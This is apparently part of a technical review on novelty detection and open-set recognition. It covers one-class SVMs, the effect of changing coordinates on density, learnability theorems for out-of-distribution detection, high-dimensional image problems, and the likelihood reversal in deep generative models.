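Suppose the dogs lie between 2 and 3 on a line and the birds between 3.5 and 4.5. The birds are good evidence that the dog region should end around 3.25, which would also exclude an unknown class of bird at 3.6. They provide no evidence about raccoons at 0, on the other side of the dogs, and an ordinary SVM would extend the dog region to include them. Scheirer and colleagues warn that even a very large collection of negatives can introduce a "negative set bias", because its contents define what counts as different from a dog. They add that even if someone knew every negative class, there would usually be too few positive examples to balance a sufficient sample of the negatives.

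Known negatives are best used to supplement the background, not replace it. In the Neyman–Pearson lemma, let q be an even mixture of a uniform density and the density of the known negatives, here birds. Where there are birds, q is high, so the classifier accepts an input as a dog only if the density of dogs is also high there. Elsewhere only the uniform part of q remains, and it still limits the region accepted as dogs. Open set risk has a similar structure, in which training error accounts for the birds and open space risk accounts for everything else.

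Whether the negatives help depends on the classes, since the one-class version of the 1-vs-set machine did better than the binary version on some object classes.

### The choice of coordinates

A classic weakness of indifference is that belief spread evenly in one set of coordinates can be uneven in another. Joseph Bertrand published a famous paradox of this kind in 1889, about the length of a random chord in a circle. The same problem arises with a factory that makes cubes with edges between 1 and 2 cm. If we know only that range and spread our belief evenly over edge lengths, a cube has a 50% chance of having an edge shorter than 1.5 cm. If we spread it evenly over volumes from 1 to 8 cm³, the chance is 34%.

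This objection applies to both approaches. If a feature x lies between 0 and 1 with density 2x, small values are rare, and the minimum-volume set of mass 0.95 rejects everything below 0.22. If we record u = x² instead, the probability that u is below t is the probability that x is below √t, which is t, so u has a uniform density and no value looks more novel than another. If we record x⁴, the order reverses, and larger values look more novel than smaller ones.

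| Recorded feature | Density at x | What the 95% minimum-volume set rejects |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2x | x below 0.22 |
| x² | 1 | Any 5% of the inputs |
| x⁴ | 1/(2x²) | x above 0.97 |

The objects and the information about them stay the same throughout. The change from x to x² is also realistic. Image files commonly store roughly the square root of the amount of light, so squaring a pixel value approximately recovers that amount.

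Open space risk changes in the same way. Suppose the training data fill the range from 0.5 to 1, inputs below 0.3 count as open space, and a classifier accepts everything from 0 to 1. Its open space risk is 30%. If we replace each input x with x², the same open space runs from 0 to 0.09 and the risk falls to 9%, although the classifier makes the same decisions.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that this can happen with almost any distribution. They assume a perfect density model to rule out estimation error, and propose that, with unlimited data, the decision about an object should not change when we transform its representation invertibly. An ideal classifier of dogs and birds satisfies this principle because an object's label does not depend on its representation, but density does not satisfy it because stretching part of the space lowers the density there.

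Their first proposition lets us choose the density in advance. For any continuous score s(x) that stays above some positive number, there is an invertible change of coordinates after which the density at each point equals s(x). In one dimension, the new coordinate is

z(x) = ∫₀ˣ p(t)/s(t) dt,

where p is the original density. With p(t) = 2t and s = 1, this gives z = x², the change that made the density uniform. In higher dimensions, it is enough to change one coordinate this way and leave the others alone.

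Fixing the shape of the distribution, for example by requiring features to follow a standard normal distribution, does not avoid the problem in two or more dimensions. Le Lan and Dinh prove in a second proposition that any two points can exchange densities while the overall distribution stays the same, so an inlier and an outlier can change roles. Their construction first makes the density uniform, then rotates a small disc by half a turn so that the two points swap places. The rotation fades to nothing towards the rim of the disc. Reversing the first step then restores the original distribution.

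Such transformations are contrived, but Le Lan and Dinh argue that cameras, image processing and downsampling already transform the data, and that few people choose these steps with novelty detection in mind. They construct an image of dark pixels with a few white ones, which a viewer would pick out as the anomalies. Each white pixel has the same density as the black ones, because the many shades of black are spread over a volume of colour space 1,000 times as large. A density threshold picks out only one particular shade of dark grey.

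The principle is also open to dispute. A classifier learns from labels which differences matter. A novelty detector has no labels for what is novel, so that information has to come from the coordinates. Someone who measures distances between images in a particular feature space assumes that images of dogs are rarely close to images of anything else. This may be a good assumption, but it is still an assumption about unknown classes. Le Lan and Dinh accept that a representation can carry such prior knowledge and ask researchers to state it.

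One way to state the assumption about unknown classes is to score inputs by the ratio of the known density to an explicit background density, which is again the Neyman–Pearson ratio. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. If the background is uniform in x, the ratio in the example is 2x. In terms of u = x², the known density is 1 and the same background has density 1/(2x), so the ratio is still 2x. The background changed between rows of the table above because "uniform" referred to a different coordinate in each row.

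Le Lan and Dinh's argument assumes that the density is positive everywhere, which limits how it applies to support estimation. If the density is zero in some region, an invertible change of coordinates keeps it zero for the same inputs, so they remain outside the support. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even slight Gaussian noise in the images makes the density positive everywhere, and they doubt that the supports of real image distributions are completely disjoint. A learner with a finite sample also has to decide how far the support extends beyond the training points, which requires a measure of distance.

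Schölkopf and colleagues see an advantage in regions over densities, but it applies only once someone has chosen the region. That choice depends on the kernel, and the Gaussian kernel depends on distances in whatever coordinates the data come in.

Changing how we record the inputs can change which ones a one-class SVM accepts. Suppose the training points are 0, 1 and 4, with ν = 2/3 and c = 1. An input at 2.25 scores 0.08, below the threshold of 0.41, so the SVM rejects it. If we record square roots instead, the training points become 0, 1 and 2, and the input becomes 1.5. Retraining gives weights of 0.41, 0.18 and 0.41 and a threshold of 0.48. The input now scores 0.50, so the SVM accepts it. Both accepted regions contain all the training points and satisfy the ν-property.

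### What no learner can guarantee

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning is the usual framework for studying whether any method can do well on unknown classes without examples of them. A problem is learnable if some algorithm, given enough training data, gets within any chosen distance of the lowest achievable error with high probability. Here, the algorithm trains only on inputs from known classes, and it must succeed for every pair of known and unknown distributions in some family. The learnability results come from work on out-of-distribution detection, but the formal problem also covers open-set recognition and, with one known class, novelty detection.

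Learning is impossible if the family of distributions is unrestricted. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* for every set of classifiers that offers a real choice between accepting and rejecting. The obstacle is that known and unknown inputs can overlap. Suppose known inputs are uniform between 0 and 2, unknown inputs are uniform between 1 and 3, and a share α of test inputs are unknown. A classifier that accepts inputs between 1 and 2 gets half the unknown inputs wrong, for an overall error of α/2. One that rejects them gets half the known inputs wrong, for an error of (1 − α)/2. Accepting is therefore better when α is below one half and worse when it is above. Since the training data contain no information about α, no algorithm can be close to the best for every α.

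Fang and colleagues derive a necessary condition from this. Any single classifier's error is linear in α, so one classifier can be nearly the best at every α only if the lowest achievable error is also linear in α. In the example, the lowest achievable error rises from 0 to 25% at α = ½ and then falls, so the condition fails.

This part of the difficulty comes from requiring success at every α. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, note that some overlapping cases become learnable when the learner knows α in advance. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove that overlap leads to a similar impossibility result even when the error is replaced with the AUROC, which does not depend on α.

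The 2022 paper shows that requiring the known and unknown supports to be disjoint is still too weak an assumption for learning with many sets of classifiers that have a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension measures a set's flexibility by the largest number of points it can label in every possible way. In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension is enough for learning. Garov and Chaudhuri strengthen this result by showing that disjoint supports do not suffice even if the learner may use any classifier.

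A finite sample is consistent with many possible supports. Suppose all the training dogs lie between 0 and 1. Dogs may fill that whole interval, or they may occupy only thin slices around the sampled points, with wolves in the gaps. Dogs and wolves have disjoint supports in both cases. A learner that accepts inputs in the gaps will wrongly accept wolves in the second case, but one that rejects them will wrongly reject dogs in the first. More data narrows the gaps but doesn't rule out wolves in them.

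### Which restrictions suffice

Garov and Chaudhuri work out which further restrictions make the problem learnable, either uniformly or non-uniformly. In uniform learning, the learner can know in advance a limit on how many examples it needs for a given accuracy, and that limit holds for the whole family. In non-uniform learning, the learner eventually has enough examples, but the number depends on the distribution.

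| Restriction, in addition to disjoint supports | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Supports more than a known distance τ apart | Yes | Yes, if the known support has a limited diameter |
| Known or unknown distribution has a density that changes at a limited rate | Yes | Yes, if the known support has a limited diameter |
| Known support is convex | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
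| Known support is convex and the known distribution has a density | Yes | No, even with a limited diameter |

The distance restriction leads to a simple learner that accepts every input within τ of a training dog. This is safe if every unknown input is more than τ from every possible dog, and the accepted region grows to cover the known class as the sample grows. Scheirer, Jain and Boult's definition of open space excludes this same region when its radius r equals τ. Assuming that unknown classes lie far from known data is therefore enough for a guarantee, but only for someone who knows a safe value of τ. The 2022 paper reaches a similar conclusion for a detector based on nearest neighbours, but Fang and colleagues doubt that the conclusion extends to benchmarks whose unknown classes resemble the known ones, because the supports may overlap.

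If the density of unknown inputs can only change slowly, few wolves can fall in the narrow gaps between dogs. Suppose the density can change by at most 1 per unit of distance and must be zero on either side of a gap 0.1 wide. It can then rise to at most 0.05 in the middle, so the gap holds at most 0.25% of the unknown inputs. With more dog examples, the gaps shrink, and accepting inputs that fall in them does almost no harm.

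Convexity means that every point between two possible dogs is also a possible dog. If dogs can lie at 2 and 3, wolves cannot lie at 2.5. The learner can therefore accept the smallest convex region around its training data without accepting any inputs from unknown classes. The assumption is implausible for images in pixel space, since the average of two dog photographs usually looks like a double exposure.

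Learning can also be possible when the number of possible inputs is finite. Fang and colleagues show that, with fully connected neural networks and disjoint supports, the problem is learnable if and only if the input space is finite and the network is large enough. Digital images meet the first condition, but the guarantee can be of little practical use because a learner can satisfy it by memorising its training images and rejecting everything else. Such a learner succeeds once it has seen nearly all the images that the known class produces, but even a 16 × 16 pixel image with 256 brightness levels can take about 10⁶¹⁶ forms.

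Another result in the 2022 paper assumes finitely many possible known distributions and a bounded input space. Learning is then possible if and only if, for each known distribution, one classifier is nearly the best both on known inputs and on every unknown distribution that could accompany it. The theorem requires a complete list of the distributions that a known class might follow. Fang and colleagues consider the finite case practical because researchers only ever have a finite number of datasets, but having a few datasets is not the same as having that list.

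They also obtain a positive result under an assumption closer to the uniform alternative, which is that an even mixture of the known and unknown distributions has a density between 1/b and b over a bounded space, for some fixed b. The upper limit prevents the unknown class from clustering too tightly. The lower limit means that known and unknown inputs together cover the whole space, so any place without dogs must contain unknown inputs. Learning then succeeds if some allowed classifier makes no errors and the set of allowed classifiers is not too flexible.

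In an earlier paper, *Learning Bounds for Open-Set Learning*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2021) built an algorithm on the uniform premise. It generates artificial inputs, for example from a uniform distribution, and estimates how dense the known data are around each one relative to the artificial inputs. Artificial inputs for which this ratio is close to zero serve as examples of one extra class, "unknown", which a neural network learns to recognise alongside the known classes. They prove that the error can approach its lowest value at a rate close to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, so four times as much data roughly halves the remaining gap. The guarantee allows an additional error, which can be as small as the user likes but has to be set in advance.

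Uniform artificial inputs can replace real inputs from an unknown class, such as raccoons, here because of two strong assumptions. The artificial inputs must cover every place where unknown inputs can fall, and the set of classifiers must include one that separates known from unknown without error. A classifier that rejects everything outside the known region then also rejects any real class that lies there, however unevenly that class's inputs are spread. The 2022 paper with the same first author calls these assumptions "very strong and unpractical".

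All these theorems concern the worst case in a family, so a detector may still work on the unknown inputs it receives in practice, despite an impossibility result. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that methods may succeed in practice because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties, such as a gap between the known and unknown inputs. The theorems still imply that a method's success on unknown classes depends on properties of those classes that cannot be confirmed from the training data.

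| | One-class SVM | Open-set recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Examples of the known data, without labels | Labelled examples of the class of interest and of other known classes |
| Premises about unknown classes | With a Gaussian kernel, they resemble no training example; for the minimum-volume set, they are spread evenly by volume | All labels are equally likely in open space; unknown classes lie far from known data; known negatives help place the boundary |
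| Guarantee | Limits on how many training points and new known inputs fall outside the region | With a suitable threshold, a compact abating probability model accepts nothing beyond a set distance from the training data; the 1-vs-set machine has no such limit |
| Guarantee for unknown classes | None without further restrictions | None for unknown classes within the accepted distance |
| Typical failure | Accepts wolves that resemble the training dogs and rejects rare dogs | Accepts wolves that lie among the dogs, or raccoons in a direction that the known negatives do not cover |

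## Why volumes and distances become uninformative for high-dimensional images

Most of the examples so far put dogs and raccoons on a line, where lengths and gaps are easy to compare. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates, because each pixel has red, green and blue values. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, uses this format. If every value lies between 0 and 1, the possible images fill a 3,072-dimensional box with sides of length 1.

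Four problems arise in a high-dimensional image space: volumes grow too fast to compare, distances become nearly equal, training sets become too small, and pixel differences do not correspond to object classes. These problems do not all affect the same methods, and solving one can leave the others unsolved.

### Almost all the volume is open space

The volume of a d-dimensional ball grows as its radius to the power d. Increasing the radius by 1% adds about 2% to the area in two dimensions, but in 3,072 dimensions it multiplies the volume by 1.01³⁰⁷², or about 2 × 10¹³.

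Open space risk is a ratio of volumes, so it barely distinguishes between classifiers in a high-dimensional space. If open space begins at a distance r from the centre of the training data, a classifier that accepts a ball of radius R, slightly larger than r, has a risk of 1 − (r/R)^d in d dimensions. The shell-modeled risk of a half-space has the same expression.

| How far R exceeds r | Risk in 2 dimensions | Risk in 3,072 dimensions |
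|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 95% |
| 1% | 2% | Above 99.99999999% |
| 100% | 75% | Above 99.99999999% |

A classifier that exceeds the limit by 1% has practically the same risk as one that exceeds it by 100%. The risk is about 1 for both, so when the learner adds it to the training error, only the training error distinguishes them. Taking logarithms of the volumes would restore a ranking, but for balls this amounts to comparing their radii, which doesn't require computing volumes.

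Small balls around the training images cover almost none of the image space. If we draw a ball of radius 10 around each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, in a box whose longest diagonal is 55, the balls together fill less than one part in 10³⁸⁸ of the box, and the rest is open space.

Sampling can't measure such volumes either. The usual method scatters random points over a box that encloses the data and counts how many fall inside the region. The largest ball that fits in a box with equal sides fills 79% of it in two dimensions and 0.25% in ten. In twenty dimensions it fills about one part in 40 million, so a million random points would probably all miss it. Thomas and colleagues give this as one reason to restrict volume-based tuning to about ten dimensions. Their other reason is that methods that train a classifier to separate the data from uniform artificial points overfit in many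 dimensions, because the data are so sparse that almost any classifier can separate the two.

The one-class SVM and the 1-vs-set machine still run on high-dimensional images, because training the first involves no volume in pixel space and the second uses the width of its slab instead. However, the growth of volume with dimension undermines the reasons given for these methods, which are that the one-class SVM targets a minimum-volume set and the 1-vs-set machine reduces open space risk.

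### Distances bunch together

If every value in two images is independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the squared difference between two corresponding values has a mean of 1/6 and a variance of 7/180. For images with 3,072 values, the squared distance has a mean of 512 and a standard deviation of √(3,072 × 7/180), or about 11. The distance is therefore close to 22.6, and about 95% of pairs are between 22.1 and 23.1 apart. The mean of the squared distance grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, but its standard deviation grows only with the square root, so the relative spread shrinks.

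*When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?* (Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, 1999) proves a general version of this for a fixed number of data points as the dimension grows. If the distances are divided by their mean and the variance of the result goes to zero, then the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest approaches 1. This is because each scaled distance approaches 1, so the smallest and largest of a fixed number of them do too. The coordinates need not be independent, and the paper constructs a case where the condition holds even though every coordinate is correlated with all the others.

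They also simulated how fast this happens, using a million uniformly distributed points. In one dimension, the farthest point was on the order of 10⁷ times as far from a query as the nearest. This ratio fell by six orders of magnitude in ten dimensions, and in twenty it was only four. Data on a plane kept the same contrast between near and far points as two-dimensional data, even when the plane was placed in a space of up to 100 dimensions.

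The effect was milder for real images. Beyer and colleagues reduced the colour histograms of about 13,500 images to 64 dimensions and ran nearest-neighbour queries on them. For 15% of the queries, at least half the images lay within three times the distance to the nearest neighbour.

A detector can still work when distances bunch together. Suppose the squared distance from a training dog averages 512 for new dogs and 600 for raccoons, with a standard deviation of 11 in both cases. A raccoon is only 8% farther away than a dog, but a threshold halfway between the averages would separate them almost perfectly, because the gap is large relative to the spread. Detection becomes difficult when the classes differ in only a few coordinates. If raccoons differ from dogs in 30 values, and this raises the squared distance by 7.5, the variation in the other 3,042 values hides the increase.

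Beyer and colleagues make a related exception for tight clusters. An input inside one is clearly closer to that cluster than to the rest of the data. If the input is outside every cluster, their theorem applies again to the choice of the nearest one. In an open-set system, a raccoon may therefore be about equally far from every known class. The system can still reject it for being far from all of them, but the label of the nearest class carries little information.

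These results concern methods that compare distances between inputs, such as Gaussian-kernel SVMs, nearest-class-mean classifiers and the Extreme Value Machine. They do not apply directly to the linear 1-vs-set machine, because it projects inputs onto one direction.

### Two ways for a Gaussian kernel to fail

The Gaussian kernel turns bunched distances into bunched similarities. Write it as exp(−γ·distance²), where γ is 1/c in the earlier notation. For independent uniform pixels, the results at two settings of γ are:

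| γ | Typical similarity of two different images | Similarity of an image to itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3,072 | 0.85, with a standard deviation of 0.003 | 1 |
| 1 | About 4 × 10⁻²²³ | 1 |

When γ = 1, the matrix of similarities between training images has ones on its diagonal and effectively zeros elsewhere. The dual problem of the one-class SVM then reduces to minimising ½Σᵢαᵢ² with weights that add up to 1. The solution gives each of the ℓ training images a weight of 1/ℓ, which never exceeds the cap of 1/(νℓ). Each training image scores 1/ℓ, entirely from its similarity to itself, so the threshold ρ is also 1/ℓ.

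A new image has no such term. Its score is an average of similarities near 10⁻²²², so it falls below 1/ℓ for any training set that could exist. The machine therefore accepts its training images and rejects every other image, whether of a dog or a raccoon. The ν-property still holds, since no training image is an outlier and all of them are support vectors. The user therefore cannot detect the problem from the training results.

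With γ = 1/3,072 the similarities vary so little that a straight line approximates the exponential well:

k(x, y) ≈ 0.85 × (1 − (‖x − y‖² − 512)/3,072).

The score of the one-class SVM is then a constant minus a multiple of Σᵢαᵢ‖x − xᵢ‖². This sum equals ‖x − m‖² plus another constant, where m = Σᵢαᵢxᵢ is the weighted average of the training images. The accepted region is therefore a ball around m, and the kernel can no longer produce curved or disconnected regions. A plain grey image lies near the centre of this ball and gets one of the highest scores, even though it looks like none of the training images.

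No intermediate value of γ avoids both failures for such data. The squared distance varies by about 11 between typical pairs, so γ has to be near 0.09 for their similarities to differ by a factor of about e. But the typical similarity is then about 10⁻²⁰, and the matrix is again close to the identity.

El Karoui (2010), in *The spectrum of kernel random matrices*, proved both limits for a broad class of random data as the numbers of observations and dimensions grow together. If the kernel divides squared distances by the dimension, the kernel matrix approaches the sum of a constant matrix, the inner products of the data, corrections for the lengths of the vectors, and a multiple of the identity. The problem becomes "essentially linear", although kernels are usually chosen to capture nonlinear structure. Without the division, the Gaussian kernel matrix approaches the identity extremely fast.

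It is less certain how far this applies to photographs. El Karoui points out that vectors in these models lie close to a sphere and are almost at right angles to one another, and real data may not have these properties. The result also depends on the amount of data. *An Equivalence Principle for the Spectrum of Random Inner-Product Kernel Matrices* (Lu and Yau, 2022) extends the theory to sample sizes that grow as a power of the dimension, where the limit depends on that power and on the shape of the kernel. A kernel could pick up more than linear structure if the number of samples were on the order of the dimension squared, which is about nine million images for 3,072 dimensions.

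### How many images a region needs

A learner that estimates the support has to see examples from every part of it. Suppose the support is a cube with sides of length 1, and divide it into cells of width h. There are h⁻ᵈ cells, and n uniformly distributed training points leave a share of about exp(−nhᵈ) of them empty. Keeping that share below 5% requires nhᵈ to be at least 3, so the narrowest cells the sample can fill have width

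h = (3/n)^(1/d).

The dimension enters the exponent because halving the width of the cells multiplies their number by 2ᵈ. With 5,000 points, the number of training images in each CIFAR-10 class, the cell width h is about 0.02 in two dimensions. In 3,072 dimensions it is 0.998, so one cell spans almost the full range of every pixel, and the sample does not show the shape of the support.

Estimating a level set of the density is similar. Averaging the data over windows of width h gives two kinds of error. One comes from the density changing within a window and is proportional to h if the density changes at a limited rate. The other is random error, proportional to 1/√(nhᵈ) because a window holds about nhᵈ points. The best width balances the two and gives an error proportional to n^(−1/(d+2)). Where the density crosses the level at a steady slope, the boundary of the estimated region is off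 by a similar amount.

| Dimensions | Exponent of n | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1/3 | 8 times as much |
| 10 | −1/12 | 4,096 times as much |
| 26 | −1/28 | 270 million times as much |
| 3,072 | −1/3,074 | About 10⁹²⁵ times as much |

A smoother density improves the exponent in the convergence rate, but the dimension stays in the exponent's denominator. Removing the dimension from the exponent requires a stronger assumption. Fang, Lu and colleagues reached a rate near 1/√n by assuming that at least one of the allowed classifiers makes no errors.

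These rates describe how close the estimated region comes to the true one, and rejecting raccoons depends on that closeness. They are consistent with the bound of Schölkopf and colleagues, which limits only how often new dogs fall outside the region. Thomas and colleagues report that adding dimensions degraded their recalibrated one-class SVM less than it degraded kernel density estimates, but their data had far fewer dimensions than an image.

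The shortage of data is a problem for methods that try to follow the shape of the data, such as density estimates, nearest-neighbour rules and the one-class SVM with a narrow kernel. The 1-vs-set machine learns only a direction and the positions of two planes, so it needs far fewer images, but its region cannot follow the shape of the data.

### Pixel distance and object class

Even exact distances would not help if they measured the wrong thing. Squared pixel distance adds up the changes at each position in the image, so it weights a change in the background the same as a change in the animal and does not account for an object having merely moved.

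A crude picture of a dog might be a white shape 10 pixels wide and 6 high on a black background. A raccoon looks the same except for a dark mask that covers 12 of the white pixels. White is 1 and black is 0 in all three colour channels.

| Image compared with the original dog | What changes | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| Raccoon in the same place | 12 pixels × 3 colours, by 1 each | 36 |
| Same dog, moved 3 pixels to the right | 36 pixels × 3 colours, by 1 each | 108 |
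| Same dog, background lightened from 0 to 0.2 | 964 pixels × 3 colours, by 0.2 each | 116 |

The moved dog and the dog on the lighter background are both farther from the original picture than the raccoon is. A Gaussian kernel of any width gives the raccoon a higher similarity to the original than either dog, because similarity always falls with distance. A one-class SVM with such a kernel, trained only on the original, accepts the raccoon whenever it accepts the moved dog.

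More training images would help if they showed the dog in every position, but this small shape fits into the frame in 23 × 27 = 621 places. With ten brightness levels for the dog and ten for the background, covering one pose of one dog takes 62,100 images, more than the entire CIFAR-10 training set. The mismatch between distance and meaning therefore makes the shortage of data worse.

This also helps explain why the one-class SVM did well on handwritten zeros. Their standard size and plain backgrounds removed much of the variation that makes pixel distance misleading.

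The problem affects every method that works on raw pixels. A linear classifier trained on frogs and birds is partly protected because it can learn to give less weight to pixels that do not help separate the two classes. But its weights are the same for every image, so they cannot adjust to where the animal appears, and the one-class SVM has no labels from which to learn weights.

### Images may lie near a low-dimensional set

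The main objection to the first three arguments is that photographs do not fill the box. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, and a random draw from the box practically never looks like a picture. If photographs lie on or near a curved surface with a few dozen dimensions, the figure of 3,072 exaggerates the difficulty. The surface's number of dimensions is called the intrinsic dimension of the data.

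*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimates the intrinsic dimension of images from distances to nearest neighbours. The number of points within a given radius grows as the radius to the power of the intrinsic dimension, so neighbours at nearly equal distances indicate a high dimension. For one image, the basic formula divides the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour by the distance to each closer neighbour, averages the logarithms of these ratios, and takes the reciprocal of the average. With k = 3, neighbours at distances 8, 9 and 10 give an estimate of about 6, while neighbours at 9.8, 9.9 and 10 give about 66.

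| Collection | Estimated intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 7–13 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 9–19 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13–26 |
| ImageNet | 26–43 |

The ranges come from using between 3 and 20 neighbours. The ImageNet images had 150,528 values each.

Pope and colleagues checked the estimator on images of known dimension, which they made with a generative adversarial network, a model that turns a list of random numbers into a picture. They let only 10 of its 128 input numbers vary, so the pictures had an intrinsic dimension of at most 10, and the estimates were around 10. They also trained networks to tell two dog breeds apart in these generated pictures. The networks needed more training examples when the pictures had a higher intrinsic dimension, but enlarging the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels across made little or no difference.

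This is good evidence that the number of pixels is the wrong measure of difficulty. The estimates of intrinsic dimension are rougher, because they assume that the density is constant around each image, and Pope and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can be sure a real collection lies near such a surface. They also found that, on real images, intrinsic dimension was not the only factor in how many examples a network needed.

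The argument that distances become uninformative is weakest when the data have a low intrinsic dimension. El Karoui's *On information plus noise kernel random matrices* (2010) studies data made of a low-dimensional signal plus high-dimensional noise of comparable size. If the noise is spherical, the squared distance between two points is approximately the squared distance between their signals plus a constant 2s, where s is the total variance of the noise. In a Gaussian kernel, this constant multiplies every similarity between different points by exp(−2γs), so their order doesn't change.

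The kernel width still matters. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each of 3,072 values gives 2s = 15.4. At γ = 1/3,072, this reduces similarities by half a percent. At γ = 1, it divides them by almost five million, while each image's similarity to itself stays at 1, so the kernel matrix can again approach the identity. Twenty-six dimensions is still a lot, since distances in the simulations by Beyer and colleagues had already lost most of their contrast at twenty.

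The argument from sample size also weakens, because the intrinsic dimension replaces the number of pixels in the exponent. Pope and colleagues cite results by Narayanan and Mitter that the number of samples needed to learn a surface grows exponentially with the surface's dimension and does not depend on the space around it. For CIFAR-10, halving the error of a density estimate would take between 2¹⁵ and 2²⁸ times as much data, or about 33,000 to 270 million times. This is far less than 10⁹²⁵ times, but still more than a class with 5,000 images can supply.

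The argument from volume hardly changes as long as we measure volume in the full box. A surface with 20 dimensions has no volume there. If we thicken it to a small radius, its volume grows roughly as that radius to the power 3,052, so a 1% increase in the radius still multiplies the volume by more than 10¹³. If we measured volume along the surface, a 1% larger radius would add only 22%, but we would need to know the surface.

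The mismatch between distance and meaning remains even if natural images lie on a low-dimensional surface. Pope and colleagues repeat an argument by Goodfellow and colleagues that changes such as contrast and brightness connect natural images to one another. These changes move an image along the surface, and so does moving a dog across the frame. Photographs of raccoons are also natural images and may lie on the same surface, between photographs of dogs.

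### Density models that preferred house numbers

If the one-class SVM fails because its kernel describes images badly, a neural network that learns the density of images might do better. Bishop proposed rejecting inputs with a low density in 1994, and by 2018 several kinds of deep generative model could produce convincing pictures and assign a density to any image. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested whether these densities identify unfamiliar images.

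Their main model was Glow, a normalizing flow. A flow is an invertible function f that maps an image x to a vector z = f(x) with a simple distribution, usually a normal one. Its log-density is

log p(x) = log p(z) + log|∂f/∂x|,

where the second term accounts for how much f stretches or shrinks volume around x. They reported results in bits per dimension, the negative log-density divided by the number of values, so a lower figure means a higher density.

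| Training data | Test images from the same collection | Images from another collection |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST digits) |

The model trained on animals and vehicles gave pictures of house numbers a higher density than new pictures of animals and vehicles. The gap was 1.075 bits per dimension, which over 3,072 dimensions makes the typical density of a house-number picture about 10⁹⁹⁴ times as high. A detector that rejects low-density images would tend to accept the house numbers and reject the new pictures of animals and vehicles.

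Nalisnick and colleagues also found this reversal in PixelCNNs and variational autoencoders. It was present throughout training, and averaging five Glow models did not remove it. A model trained on house numbers did not assign higher density to CIFAR-10 than to house numbers. Images of a single colour received the highest density of all.

They attribute the reversal to variance. If two collections have roughly the same average image, and the log-density curves downwards around it, the collection with less spread gets the higher density on average. Summed over pixel positions, the variances of the three colour channels are 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10, and 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN. The SVHN house numbers therefore "sit inside" the CIFAR-10 distribution. Moving the pixels of any image towards grey also raised its density. The derivation is approximate and covers only flows whose volume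 term is the same for every image, but these flows also showed the reversal.

A perfect density model can have the same defect. Suppose the 3,072 values of a known image are independent standard normal variables, and those of an unknown image have the same mean but half the standard deviation. The log-density of the known distribution at x is a constant minus ½‖x‖². For known images, ‖x‖² is close to 3,072, with a standard deviation of 78, and for unknown images it is close to 768. Unknown images therefore almost always have a higher density than known ones, and the AUROC of low density as a novelty score is close to 0%. The minimum-volume set of mass 0.95 is a ball centred on the origin, so it accepts practically every unknown image, even though almost no known images lie that close to the origin.

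This also applies to the one-class SVM, which accepts images close to the average training image when its kernel is wide. The average squared distance from the dataset's mean is the sum of the variances above, which is 189 for CIFAR-10 and 156 for SVHN. If the two means coincide, as Nalisnick and colleagues assume in their analysis, SVHN's house numbers are on average closer to the CIFAR-10 mean than CIFAR-10 images are. Under the same assumption, the average squared distance is 378 between two CIFAR-10 images but 345 between a CIFAR-10 image and a house number, so the unknown class looks more familiar than the known ones by pixel distance.

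In the normal example, a rule that rejects unusually high densities as well as low ones would catch the unknown images. Nalisnick and colleagues proposed a test of this kind in 2019, which checks whether inputs have the density typical of the training data. It cannot flag an unknown class whose images also have that density.

Other repairs followed. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists several:

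- likelihood ratios, which compare the density with that under a background model
- WAIC, which penalises inputs on which an ensemble of models disagrees
- corrections for complexity, which allow for simple images being easier to compress
- likelihood regret, which measures how much the likelihood of one input would rise if the model were refitted to it

The paper objects that all of them reduce a model's output to one or a few numbers. Its own method keeps more of the model's internal responses, but it evaluates inputs in batches, which is easier than evaluating a single image.

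Researchers are still studying the reversal. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reproduced it with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, a collection of faces, and found it strongest when the training images are more complex than the unfamiliar ones. The reversal may occur mainly with images, since *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) starts from the premise that it is rare in tabular data.

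*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) corrects the density ranking without retraining the flow. The method compares each input with a memory bank of familiar images and perturbs it more strongly the less it resembles them, which lowers the density of unfamiliar inputs. On standard benchmarks, familiar images then received higher densities than unfamiliar ones. The method also worked when the flow received only noise in place of the image, so the information about which inputs were unfamiliar must have come from the comparison with the memory bank.

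## One-class methods tested on images, from raw pixels to learned features

If pixel distance is a poor guide to what an image shows, one-class methods should work better with features that describe the image's content better. Several experiments test this by using the same simple detector with different features.

### Training on one class, testing on ten

Researchers usually build the test from a labelled image dataset such as CIFAR-10. They train a detector on the 5,000 training images of one class, such as dogs, and compute a novelty score for all 10,000 test images. The 1,000 dog images count as known, and the 9,000 images from the other nine classes count as unknown. They repeat this with each class in turn as the known one and average the ten AUROCs.

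With only one known class, this is a test of novelty detection and not of open-set recognition.

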